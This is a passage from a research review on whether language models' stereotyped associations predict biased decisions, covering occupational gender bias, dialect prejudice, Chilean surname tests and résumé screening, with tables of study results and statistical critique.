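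Sivakumar and colleagues also report only the six of BBQ's nine categories where the correlation was statistically significant. This leaves out weak results, and treating repeated seeds as independent makes a correlation more likely to count as significant.

### Keeping the order but not the size

The size of the biases changes greatly even though the correlations are high. The table shows the average bias in percentage points for three of the models. Grammar determines the answer in Type 2 sentences but not in Type 1 sentences.

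| Model and format | Type 1 | Type 2 | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, association | 46.01 | 27.73 | 36.87 |
| Llama 3 8B, zero-shot | 48.69 | 7.30 | 27.79 |
| Llama 3 70B, association | 38.37 | 5.55 | 21.96 |
| Llama 3 70B, zero-shot | 17.09 | 2.67 | 9.88 |
| Falcon 40B, association | 39.73 | 19.20 | 29.46 |
| Falcon 40B, zero-shot | 45.41 | 11.04 | 28.23 |

In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell by more than half, although the correlation across occupations was 0.94. In Llama 3 8B, the average bias fell by almost three quarters on Type 2 sentences but rose slightly on Type 1. Falcon showed the same pattern with smaller changes. In Llama 3 8B and Falcon, the direction of the bias carried over to the task, but its size shrank only where the sentence provided decisive evidence. The logistic model of a decision predicts this result.

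Llama 3 70B fits this explanation less well, because its bias also fell on Type 1 sentences, from 38 to 17 points. A more capable model may make better use of the clues in the meaning of these sentences. It may also choose "Unknown" more often, which only the multiple-choice format allows. In Havinga's test with children's phrases, clef-flash answered "girl" 85 per cent of the time when it had to guess, but chose "can't tell" for every phrase without a clue when that was an option. Part of the fall in bias could therefore come from the answer format.

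The correlations are also weak evidence about Type 2 sentences, because they combine both types. In zero-shot prompting, Llama 3 8B's average bias was nearly seven times as large on Type 1 sentences, where grammar doesn't help the model, as on Type 2. Type 1 sentences therefore largely determine each occupation's combined score and the 0.98 correlation.

Nor does a high correlation within each model mean that the association score can rank the models. The few-shot results for Type 2 sentences show this for all four:

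| Model | Association | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 27.73 | 5.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.40 | 12.77 |
| Falcon 40B | 19.20 | 15.38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.55 | 2.77 |

The largest model is the least biased in both columns, but the other three rank in opposite orders. Three models would do so by chance one time in six, so this doesn't establish a negative relationship. But a developer who chose among those three by association score would have picked the one with the largest bias on the task.

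### Changing the prompt

Mackraz and colleagues tried to push the models towards fair or biased answers. An instruction to promote gender equality lowered the average bias of Llama 3 8B from 27.79 to 25.83 points in zero-shot prompting, while one to embrace "misogyny and gender bias" raised it to 32.79. Even the most effective fairness instruction they found for Falcon left its zero-shot bias slightly higher than with a neutral prompt. Across all the models and instructions, the correlation with the association scores never fell below 0.92.

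The choice of worked examples mattered more, but only when there were many of them. With 3 to 30 examples, Mackraz and colleagues found no consistent benefit from anti-stereotypical ones. Sivakumar and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B up to 100. With 100, its average bias was 30.64 points when the examples were pro-stereotypical and 20.55 when they were anti-stereotypical. It fell to 15.13 when the examples were anti-stereotypical and more of them covered the occupations with the largest biases.

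In that last test, the examples often reversed the bias on Type 2 sentences, where grammar gives the answer, even for strongly stereotyped jobs such as carpenter. The overall correlation with the association scores was still 0.91, so a reader who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the model's stereotypes had carried over almost intact.

Sivakumar and colleagues also tested ways to reduce bias. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain which answers relied on stereotypes before answering left its bias slightly higher, at 29.03 points. Two other methods had much larger effects. One replaces the wording with neutral placeholders, then prompts the model again with the original terms. The other puts a reversed stereotype before the question, such as "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", or a milder version with "most".

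| Method | Llama 3 8B, bias | Llama 3 8B, correlation | Llama 3 70B, bias | Llama 3 70B, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.79 | 0.98 | 9.88 | 0.94 |
| Neutral placeholders | 5.67 | 0.69 | 5.98 | 0.88 |
| Reversed stereotype, "all" | 18.05 | −0.62 | 28.96 | −0.80 |
| Reversed stereotype, "most" | 9.33 | −0.47 | 18.12 | −0.74 |

Harmless statements such as "all people are alive" left Llama 3 8B's bias at about 29 points and its correlation at 0.98, so the model's gains didn't come just from adding a sentence.

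The results for Llama 3 70B show that a lower correlation can accompany more bias, although Sivakumar and colleagues treat it as a sign that less bias has transferred. Placeholders cut the model's bias by about 40 per cent while the correlation stayed high. The "all" statement turned the correlation strongly negative but nearly tripled the bias, because the model now favoured the opposite gender for each job. In the formula z = other evidence + w × a, the prompt had made w negative, so the association scores still predicted which occupations would have large gaps, but with the wrong sign.

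The correlation didn't weaken when Llama 3 8B wrote out its reasoning before answering, either; it was 0.98. The average bias was higher with reasoning (34.41 points) than without it (27.79), and on Type 2 sentences it was more than twice as large. The model's accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences also fell, from 91.5 to 82.6 per cent. These figures contradict Sivakumar and colleagues' description of reasoning as fairer overall than the other forms of prompting. The results come from one small model from 2024, which wrote out its reasoning only because it was prompted to, so they are a poor guide to newer models trained to reason.

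### Before and after instruction tuning

In the main experiments, the "pre-trained" models had already been instruction-tuned. To separate the effect of tuning from that of prompting, Sivakumar and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Mistral and Falcon. In the association format, tuning lowered the average bias from 40.87 to 34.06 points in Mistral and from 30.93 to 29.46 in Falcon. Across occupations, the scores before and after tuning correlated at 0.99 in Mistral and 0.98 in Falcon. When the base versions were prompted directly, their scores also correlated with their association scores at 0.96 or higher.

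In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested four versions of the open model OLMo 3 7B: the base model and the versions produced by three successive stages of further training. They had each version write stories about workers in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state the worker's gender. The odds that the model made the worker a woman rose with each stage, to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model. A 3.14-fold increase in the odds would raise a 50 per cent share of women to 76 per cent, and a 10 per cent share to 26 per cent.

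Despite this shift, male-dominated jobs such as carpenter and mechanic remained the least likely to go to women. Later training had moved all the occupations towards women but largely kept their stereotyped order. The final model would therefore look biased towards women on average, although a comparison of carpenters with secretaries would still show the old stereotype.

Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model completed the opening of a story while the later versions followed an instruction to write one. Gadhia and colleagues couldn't explain the shift from the data for the first training stage. Female words were only 7.7 per cent more common than male ones in that data, and most mentions of the chosen occupations were male. An earlier study, *How far can bias go?* (2024), compared an older OLMo model's outputs with its training text for 220 occupations.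 Gadhia and colleagues say that instruction tuning in that study reduced some of the disparities but preserved the stereotypes.

### Whether this overturns earlier findings

Sivakumar and colleagues argue that their results invalidate the assumption that bias doesn't transfer from a pre-trained model to its adapted versions. They justify using a single measure by saying that mismatched measures could explain why earlier studies found no correlation. Using one measure rules out that explanation. Because the model's weights are also unchanged, the results don't include any effect of fine-tuning.

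This is a reasonable defence, and Katô and Miyao's work on word vectors also showed that matching the two tests can raise a correlation dramatically. But here the tests are so closely matched that they are hardly separate. In both, the model must decide which occupation a pronoun refers to, in the same sentences. The researchers even report accuracy for the "association" format, which was 80.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B. That format is closer to a coreference test without answer options than to a test with no task. The correlation of 0.94 therefore shows that two versions of one test give consistent results, but not that a different test that is easier to run could replace it.

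A comparison with separate tests gave much weaker results. Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2024), in *The Gaps between Pre-train and Downstream Settings in Bias Evaluation and Debiasing*, tested eight small language models on three association tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. They correlated the scores with gender bias in question answering, inference and coreference, using each model as one data point.

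| Association test | After fine-tuning | With prompting |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.34 to 0.42 |
| StereoSet | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.38 to 0.44 |
| Multilingual Bias Evaluation | −0.02 to 0.12 | 0.29 to 0.35 |

All nine correlations were higher with prompting, which supports the idea that fine-tuning weakens the link. But none was close to 0.94, and none reached the 0.71 needed for significance with only eight models. The models were also small, with at most 256 million parameters. Despite these more favourable results, Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin warned that deploying a model without testing its bias on the task would be a substantial risk.

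The unit of comparison explains part of the gap between 0.44 and 0.94, but it can't explain every disagreement in the literature. Steed and colleagues also compared occupations within one model and found a correlation of only 0.43. But they used a fine-tuned masked model and two separate measures, so their lower correlation doesn't show that prompting makes bias transfer. The high correlations also don't contradict the studies that compared whole models.

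Sivakumar and colleagues use the word "transfer" but make no causal claim. They looked for a mechanism in Mistral's 1,024 attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. The heads behaved almost identically in the two formats, which is consistent with both answers drawing on the same associations. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads with their average output lowered the average bias from 34 to 27 points, with most of the improvement on Type 2 sentences. The researchers measured this only in the association format, so they did not test whether the same edit would make the multiple-choice answers fairer.

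## Association and decision tests run on the same chat models

Sivakumar and colleagues got their high correlations by presenting one coreference test in two formats. A stricter check is to give a chat model an association test and a separate decision about people, then compare the results. In some studies that have done this, models that linked a group with a trait also made decisions that fitted the link. In Abdullah X's study of Chilean surnames, however, strong links between surnames and status had almost no effect on applicants' scores.

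### Assigning two people to two roles

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote an association test and a decision test for each of 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. In the association test, a chat model sorts words between two people. In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns each of them to one of two options. In one item, Julia and Ben, a young married couple, are running a workshop on weddings and another on management, and the model has to suggest who should lead which. In another, a Black child and a White child enter a drawing competition, and the model has to choose which child draws "painful" and which draws "joyful".

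The eight models date from 2024 or earlier and include GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 Chat. GPT-4 looked almost unbiased on older benchmarks. For 98 per cent of BBQ's ambiguous questions, it correctly answered that there wasn't enough information. But when it sorted words between "black" and "white", it produced one response, which Bai and colleagues report was not a fluke, that assigned all eight positive words to "white" and all eight negative words to "black".

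Averaged over the models, 19 of the 21 stereotypes showed a significant bias on each test, but the two exceptions differed between the tests. Asian and Hispanic names had no significant association with negative words, yet the models' decisions were biased against people with those names, for instance by steering them towards lower-status jobs. For Buddhism and body weight, the models showed a significant association but no significant bias in their decisions. Using the association test to predict biased decisions would therefore have given the wrong answer for four of the 21 stereotypes.

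The decisions were also less biased than the associations. If each decision was scored as 0 or 1, the published test statistic implies that about 61 per cent followed the stereotype, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased model. The models refused about 20 per cent of the decision prompts but none of the word-sorting prompts.

To measure how well associations predicted decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do both tests in a single prompt, so that each association score had a decision to go with it. They then fitted a logistic regression:

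log odds of a stereotyped decision = constant + 0.986 × association score

Raising the association score by 1 multiplies the odds of a stereotyped decision by e^0.986, or 2.68. If GPT-4 made a stereotyped decision half the time after a neutral word list (a score of 0), it would do so about 73 per cent of the time after a fully stereotyped list (a score of 1).

Running both tests in a single prompt weakens this evidence. When GPT-4 chooses who should lead the wedding workshop, the words it has just assigned to Julia are still in its context, and a language model tends to continue a text consistently. The word list could therefore influence the decision directly, and running the tests separately might show a weaker relationship.

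Scores from word vectors predicted the decisions less well than the prompted test did. GPT-4's own vectors are private, so Bai and colleagues used vectors from two other OpenAI models. Scores from these vectors correlated with GPT-4's word choices at 0.36 across individual prompts and at 0.72 across stereotypes. Using another model's vectors could explain the weaker predictions, but the prompted test also predicted decisions better in Llama 3 8B, an open model.

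Bai and colleagues then removed the comparison by having GPT-4 write a profile of one person and answer yes or no to a single assignment. The table gives the average share of yes answers.

| | Favourable assignment | Unfavourable assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalised group | 97% | 85% |
| Other group | 93% | 59% |

They conclude that GPT-4 is less biased when it judges people one at a time. That is clear for favourable assignments, where the marginalised group did slightly better. But GPT-4 was still 26 points more willing to give an unfavourable assignment to someone from the marginalised group. This is a large difference, so judging people one at a time seems to have removed only part of the bias.

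*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which took a similar approach, also reports that stronger associations significantly predicted discriminatory choices, in this case in medical decisions. The study tested ten models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, on 24 sets of medical stereotypes. All ten had biased associations, with the highest averages for race (0.61) and socioeconomic status (0.56).

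### Judging people by how they write

A researcher can use dialect to signal a group without naming it. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models responded to African American English and Standard American English. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* lists GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 among the models tested, so the results describe older models.

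The method puts a message into a frame such as "He says '...'. He is" and records the probability of each trait as the next word. With pairs of messages that have the same meaning, the score for a trait t is:

q(t) = average of log [P(t | dialect message) / P(t | standard message)]

If "lazy" has a probability of 0.003 after the dialect message and 0.002 after the standard one, that pair contributes log 1.5, or 0.41. A positive score means the model links the trait with the dialect.

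The models' answers depended on whether the prompt named the group. Gupta's *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect*, a report on the study, lists "brilliant", "ambitious" and "intelligent" among the words models produced about Black people, and "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant" among those they produced about people who wrote in Black dialect. The models also gave speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them and sentence them to death in hypothetical trials.

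These decisions fit the traits that the models linked with the dialect but not those they linked with Black people when the group was named, so a test that named the group would have predicted bias in the wrong direction. An association test therefore needs to signal the group in the same way as the decision task. The difference in signals may also explain why the dialect results differ from those of Karvonen and Marks, who signalled race mainly through candidates' names and found that newer models favoured Black candidates.

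However, the way people wrote was the only evidence the models had about them, whereas a real court or employer has much more. The job test is also close to an association test, because it measures which occupations become more probable after a dialect message and involves no vacancy or application.

### German dialects

Bui and colleagues adapted both of Bai and colleagues' tests to compare a writer of standard German with a writer of one of seven dialects. They used ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, and six traits from research on how Germans perceive dialect speakers. In the decision test, the model writes profiles of the two writers and then makes a recommendation. For "uneducated", two job seekers are at a careers fair, and the model might have to send one to a stall hiring psychiatrists and the other to one hiring farmworkers. For "rural", the model recommends where each writer should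 buy a home.

Each decision scores 1 if it follows the stereotype and −1 if it goes against it. The average has the same range as the association score, but the two scores measure different things. Ten models, six traits and two ways of signalling the dialect (naming it or showing a passage) give 120 combinations for each test.

| | Association test | Decision test |
|---|---|---|
| Combinations with no significant bias | 7 of 120 | 3 of 120 |
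| GPT-5 Mini, "uneducated", dialect shown | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Larger model more biased, dialect named | 14 of 19 | 17 of 18 |
| Larger model more biased, dialect shown | 18 of 20 | 22 of 22 |

The last two rows count only significant differences between a larger and a smaller model from the same family. A score of 0.91 means GPT-5 Mini followed the stereotype in about 95 per cent of its decisions. As in the association test, naming the dialect usually produced more bias in the decisions than showing it.

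The agreement does not hold for "friendly", the one positive trait. Nine of the 14 significant associations for this trait linked the dialect speaker with unfriendly words, yet Bui and colleagues found that the decisions generally matched the human view of dialect speakers as friendly. The decision items may partly explain this difference. In one, the model recommends who should help a "distant" new co-worker settle in and who should help a "chatty" one. A model could match people who are alike, or it could assign a friendly person to the distant colleague.

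The profiles suggest how the stereotypes reach the decisions. For the "uneducated" items, most models often described the writer of standard German with words such as "researcher", "professor" and "academic". Once a model has described a writer as a professor, it is reasonable to recommend that person for a psychiatrist's job. The bias is in the details that the model invented, much as summarisers added a nationality that the article had not mentioned. The model would have had less to invent if the profiles had come from real applications.

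Bui and colleagues compared dialect with standard German text to which they had added random errors. Every trait except "friendly" was more strongly associated with dialect than with the error-filled text, so the high scores don't come simply from treating dialect as badly written German.

A strong association may partly reflect facts about society that a model has learned. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) examines a variety of Dutch that grew out of contact between migrant communities in cities. Larger and newer models linked Straattaal vocabulary more strongly with people from a migrant background, and Dutch participants also made this link. The study included no decision tasks, so it can't show whether these models would treat Straattaal speakers differently.

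### Chilean surnames

Abdullah X tested a case in which the application contains the evidence and the model only has to score it. Of the 30 surnames used, ten belong to Santiago's elite, ten are common, and ten are rare but have no particular link with status. The study included the rare names because elite surnames are also rare, and a model might respond to rarity rather than status.

Each of the eight models answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses, in three kinds of test:

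- In the forced association test, the model divided 100 points among types of university or secondary school that someone with the surname might have attended.
- A second association test let the model answer that a surname wasn't enough to go on.
- In the decision test, the model scored 192 invented profiles for university admission, a job, a research fellowship or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name.

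The table gives the average result for elite surnames minus the average for common ones. "Equivalent" means the data rule out a difference of 0.10 standard deviations or more in either direction, a margin the study set in advance.

| Model | Forced association, points | Decision, score points | Decision, standard deviations | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.010 | 0.000 | Yes |
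| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 | Yes |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 | No |

The association was significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano, which still gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than rare ones. None of the associations led to a clear advantage in the decisions. Gemini had the strongest association in the table but almost no difference in its scores.

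The results changed again when the models could decline to guess on the grounds that a name wasn't enough. Gemini guessed for every elite surname and for none of the others. Claude guessed for all the elite surnames, 45 per cent of the common ones and 70 per cent of the rare ones. Four models, including GPT-5.4 Mini, always declined. GPT-5.4 Mini therefore showed an association of 40.80 points when it had to guess and none when it could decline.

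An effect small enough to pass the equivalence test can still matter in a competitive selection. If scores follow a normal distribution and only the top 10 per cent of applicants succeed, an advantage of 0.10 standard deviations would raise a group's success rate to about 11.9 per cent. But the five models that passed the test had estimated effects of at most 0.031.

Llama 4 Maverick is the one possible exception, with a small advantage for elite surnames (p = 0.04). With eight independent tests and no real effects, at least one would reach that level of significance about 28 per cent of the time. The two GPT models did not meet the equivalence standard because their estimates were imprecise, and both estimates slightly favoured common surnames. An earlier exploratory round gave a clearer result for GPT-5.4 Mini, with a difference of only 0.002 points over 2,000 admission prompts.

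### How much the surname correlation can show

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true correlation could be anywhere from strongly negative to strongly positive.

The sign of the correlation depends on the units. The figure of 0.201 uses raw score points, but scores from Llama and DeepSeek span a much narrower range than those from the other models, so a one-point difference is larger relative to that range. Correlating the associations with the standardised effects in the table gives about −0.19.

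Abdullah X also matched ten elite surnames with ten common ones and compared the pairs within each model, which gives 80 data points. The correlation was 0.065. If the points were independent, the confidence interval would run from about −0.16 to 0.28, which would exclude a strong relationship. But many points share a model or a surname pair, so the real interval is probably wider.

A more basic problem with both correlations is that the decision effects are so close to zero that there was little for any association score to predict. The individual results for Gemini and Claude are better evidence. They show that a model can have a very strong association and not use it when scoring an application, but not that the same would happen in a task where models do treat the groups differently.

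The main prompts gave the model explicit weights for the evidence, which made it easy to ignore the surname. Gemini's scores correlated at 0.996 with those from the study's formula, leaving almost no room for a surname to influence them. But the weights can't fully explain the small surname effects, because Qwen's scores correlated with the formula at only 0.670 and its surname effect was still tiny. In another set of prompts, Abdullah X removed the weights and kept the evidence. No difference between elite and common surnames was significant after correction for the number of tests.

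The profiles were synthetic, with the evidence laid out neatly. A real file might contain a vague reference or an unexplained gap in employment, which leaves more to interpretation. The study had also planned to repeat some runs, try English prompts and compare two providers of DeepSeek. Its rules cancelled these tests if spending passed $6.75, and the project had spent $7.10, so the possible effect in Llama remains unchecked.

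Qwen gave significantly lower scores to profiles with a name than to profiles without one. The drop was 2.74 points for elite surnames, 3.28 for common ones and 5.81 for rare ones. This effect was unrelated to status, and an association test about universities could not have predicted it. An audit that compared only elite and common surnames would have missed it.

### Training with human feedback

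If training with human feedback changes what a model says about a group but not how it treats the group, association scores could fall while decisions stay the same. Hofmann and colleagues found the strongest covert bias in models that had received such training. The University of Chicago's *AI is biased against speakers of African American English, study finds* reports that human monitoring curbed overt racism but had no effect on dialect bias. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 in many ways besides its training on human feedback, so comparing finished models can't isolate the cause.

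Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, did the training themselves, applying three methods to Llama 3 8B and one of them to Mistral. They mostly used a public dataset of judgements about which responses are more helpful or less harmful. They used Hofmann and colleagues' score to measure associations before and after training. To measure overt associations, they replaced the messages with labels such as "Black" and "White".

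The table gives the change in Llama 3 8B's trait scores after direct preference optimisation, one of the methods. Positive values are shifts towards African American English or, in the last row, African Americans.

| Group signal | Average change | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect, messages with the same meaning | +0.175 | 0.031 |
| Dialect, messages with different meanings | −0.026 | 0.201 |
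| Race named | −0.365 | 0.232 |

The small standard deviation in the first row suggests that the traits all moved by about the same amount. Training therefore hardly changed which traits the model linked most with the dialect. When the prompt named the race, the traits moved further and less evenly. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that overt associations are easier to change than covert ones. The middle row makes this less certain, because individual covert associations also moved by different amounts when the messages had different meanings.

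The order of training also mattered. Feedback training changed Llama's overt trait scores by an average of only −0.032 when it followed fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, which is the order developers usually use.

Their results don't fully match the earlier finding that models show prejudice against the dialect but not when the prompt names African Americans. Llama linked both very unfavourable and very favourable traits with the dialect, and neutral ones with standard English. When the prompt named African Americans, the top traits were unfavourable on average in every model they compared. The job results were closer to the earlier finding, because almost every model linked the dialect with less prestigious work when the dialect and standard English messages had different meanings.

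Barnhart and colleagues measured only associations, so their experiment can't show whether feedback training makes decisions fairer. It does suggest that developers should not treat a better score on a test that names the group as evidence that the model will decide more fairly when the only clue to the group is how someone writes.

### Reasoning before answering

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, ran Bai and colleagues' association test with and without this step on 15 stereotypes. These are the average scores, where 0 is neutral and 1 is the maximum:

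| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result for Claude is the clearest, because the researchers could switch reasoning on and off in the same model. Its score fell by 69 per cent with reasoning on. The score in the first row fell by about as much, but that row compares two models, GPT-4.1 and o3, and other differences between them could explain the fall. Llama has no built-in reasoning mode, so the researchers prompted it to think step by step.

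To find out whether reasoning weakens associations in general, Apsel and Jones repeated the test with words such as "cause", which tends to appear near bad things, and "restore", which tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning made no significant difference to these associations in any of the models. A likely explanation is that some models recognise a social stereotype as they reason and then avoid it in the answer. If so, the association is still in the model, and the model might not avoid it in a decision that doesn't look like a test of stereotypes. Apsel and Jones leave open how their scores relate to real decisions.

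How much a model reasons can reveal an association. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, told models how to sort names, either in line with a stereotype (men with career, women with family) or against it. Because the instruction determined the answer, they counted the tokens the models wrote before answering. On average, o3-mini used 53 per cent more tokens when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two smaller open models also used more in most of the tests.

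Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse for race and gender, using more tokens when the instruction followed the stereotype. Its reasoning often identified the test, and 16 per cent of it mentioned the Implicit Association Test by its initials. About 84 per cent of Claude's refusals were of instructions that followed the usual association, whereas 85 per cent of o3-mini's were of instructions that went against it.

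Token counts are only indirect evidence of bias in decisions about people. A model can use more tokens on an unexpected pairing and still give the answer the instruction requires. Lee and Lai did not test whether models with larger differences in token counts make more biased decisions.

Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce bias in tasks either. In Jia and colleagues' medical study, it made no significant difference to the size of the bias. In Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues' *BIASTRACE* (2026), two Qwen3 models answered BBQ questions with their reasoning visible. Wrong answers that followed a stereotype were rare, at 0.72 per cent. Their strongest predictor was "overthinking", in which the model repeatedly expressed doubt or returned to the same options. This is only a correlation, and a confusing question could cause both the long reasoning and the wrong answer.

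Telling the larger Qwen3 model to rely on the context and beware of bias reduced its error rate on ambiguous questions from 1.30 to 0.16 per cent. But it raised the error rate on questions whose context contained the answer from 11 to 29 per cent, mostly because the model now answered "unknown".

### Why the studies disagree

The studies that found a link and the one that didn't gave their models very different decisions.

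| | Bai and colleagues | Bui and colleagues | Abdullah X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Assign two people to two options | Assign two people to two options | Score one application |
| Evidence about the people | Profiles the model wrote | Profiles the model wrote, after a label or writing sample | Four relevant criteria |
| Neutral result | Only by refusing, or on average | Only by refusing, or on average | The same score for both names |
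| Relation to the association test | Same stereotype | Same trait | Status in one, merit in the other |

Choosing between two people can magnify a slight preference, just as acting on a model's top answer can. If a model rates Ben at 70.1 and Julia at 70.0 for leading a management workshop, Ben gets the workshop every time. Bias fell when Bai and colleagues replaced the comparison with single yes-or-no decisions, which supports this explanation. They suggest that feedback training may contribute, because the people who give the feedback usually compare responses.

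The amount of evidence probably matters as well. In the logistic illustration, a fixed association had much less effect when the other evidence was strong. In the drawing competition, the model has only the details it invented about the two children, whereas the Chilean applications supply plenty of evidence. Hofmann and colleagues' trials supplied very little evidence, and dialect affected the verdict even though each trial had a single defendant, so an association can affect a decision that involves no comparison.

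The decision tests also repeat much of the association test, since linking Julia with "wedding" is nearly the same as assigning her to a wedding workshop. Bai and colleagues deliberately matched the two tests because mismatched tests could have hidden a relationship in earlier work, and they acknowledge that this may make the decisions less realistic. In the Chilean study, by contrast, guessing that someone went to an elite school doesn't imply that the person deserves a higher score. A model might even give more credit to an applicant who achieved the same results with fewer advantages.

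The statistics also describe different relationships. Bai and colleagues' regression compares individual GPT-4 responses, whereas the correlation of 0.201 compares eight models, so one can be strong and the other weak.

None of these studies varied the format, the evidence and the overlap between the tests one at a time. The Chilean profiles would suit such an experiment. A researcher could give the same models two applications with equally strong evidence, one with an elite surname and one with a common surname, and ask them to choose one. If the models usually chose the elite applicant, they had a preference that the single scores did not show. The researcher could then gradually strengthen the common applicant's evidence to measure how much stronger it had to be to offset the surname.

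## Evidence from realistic tasks and deployed hiring systems

Most of the decisions in bias tests are short and artificial. For example, a test may ask a chat model to invent two job candidates and choose between them, which employers rarely do to fill a vacancy. Studies of longer writing tasks, résumé screening and a commercial hiring system come closer to real use. Most of these studies don't include an association test, so much of their evidence about what such tests predict is indirect.

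### Stories, personas and language exercises

Lum and colleagues directly compared the association test that uses fragments such as "accountant is" with three writing tasks. All four tests used the 40 occupations from WinoBias. In the writing tasks, the models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to do the job, a profile of a worker who uses an AI product, and a short paragraph for someone learning English. Each model wrote 30 or 64 texts per job and task, and the researchers used the pronouns to classify each text as about a man or a woman.

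They then calculated the same three scores for every test. Here m is the male share for an occupation and f is the female share:

- Neutrality is the average of |m − f| over all occupations.
- Skew is the average of m − f.
- The stereotype score is the average share that matches the job's majority gender minus the share that doesn't.

Suppose a model makes 80 per cent of carpenters male and 80 per cent of nurses female. Its neutrality and stereotype scores for these two jobs are both 0.6, but its skew is 0 because the two leanings cancel out.

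Lum and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 or earlier. They couldn't get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the comparison with the association test covers only three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. These are the rank correlations between the association test and each writing task:

| Writing task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
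| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| Language exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and none does.

The association test also did not help in choosing the least biased model. Among the three Llama 2 models, the 13-billion-parameter version looked least biased on the association test but was least biased in only three of the nine writing comparisons, which a random choice would match on average. Among all seven models, the one that looked least biased on the association test was never the least biased in the matching writing task. A random choice would be right about 1.3 times in nine, and would have about a one-in-four chance of being wrong all nine times if the comparisons were independent, so this result is not clearly worse than chance.

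The selection exercise is flawed because Lum and colleagues counted the most negative skew or stereotype score as the least biased. A model that made every worker female would therefore rank as less biased on skew than a perfectly balanced one. The flaw doesn't affect the neutrality scores, whose correlations were the weakest on average.

A short task test was no better at predicting bias in writing tasks. In the 2024 version of the paper, Lum and colleagues took the benchmark's stereotype score from WinoBias coreference questions. The same Llama 2 model had the lowest benchmark scores but was the least biased in only two of the nine writing comparisons.

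The writing tasks hardly predicted one another either. Averaged over the three scores, the rank correlation was 0.04 between stories and personas, 0.06 between stories and exercises, and 0.18 between personas and exercises.

Seven models from two families are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The correlation of 0.57, for example, is compatible with a true value from about −0.3 to 0.9. A check within the Llama 2 models is more informative because it compares 40 occupations, and Lum and colleagues found no relationship there either.

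That result contrasts with the correlations of at least 0.94 that Sivakumar and colleagues found across the same occupations. They kept the sentences the same and changed only how the model answered, whereas Lum and colleagues compared a single next word with a whole story. The fragment "accountant is" may also be a poor test, because words such as "he" or "female" rarely follow it, so the score depends on how the model divides a small amount of probability. Rewording the fragment did change the results more than rewording the writing prompts. But the correlations across occupations stayed low when Lum and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, so noise from the wording probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

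The writing tasks are more realistic than the fragment, but Lum and colleagues did not validate them against real use or measure their effects on readers. They advise a teacher who worries about gender balance in language exercises to test the model on the exercises the teacher plans to use.

### Opposite gaps in résumé screening

A screening system can treat women and men unequally in every occupation and still show no gap on average. In an experiment published in *PNAS* in November 2026, language models wrote and screened résumés. SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) quotes an outside expert, Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who explains that the models penalised women in occupations where women are the minority and men in occupations where men are. The two effects offset each other, so the average gap was close to zero.

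The gaps in individual occupations were modest. Scores differed by about 2.7 per cent in the most segregated occupations, and recommended salaries differed by an average of 1.6 per cent, or about 79 dollars on a monthly salary of 5,000. But in occupations where women hold fewer than 10 per cent of jobs, a female candidate was 4.8 percentage points less likely to pass the first screening.

An illustrative comparison of two models shows how this cancelling can mislead a researcher. Links to "she" are again positive and links to "he" negative, and the gap is now the percentage of women who pass the screening minus the percentage of men who do.

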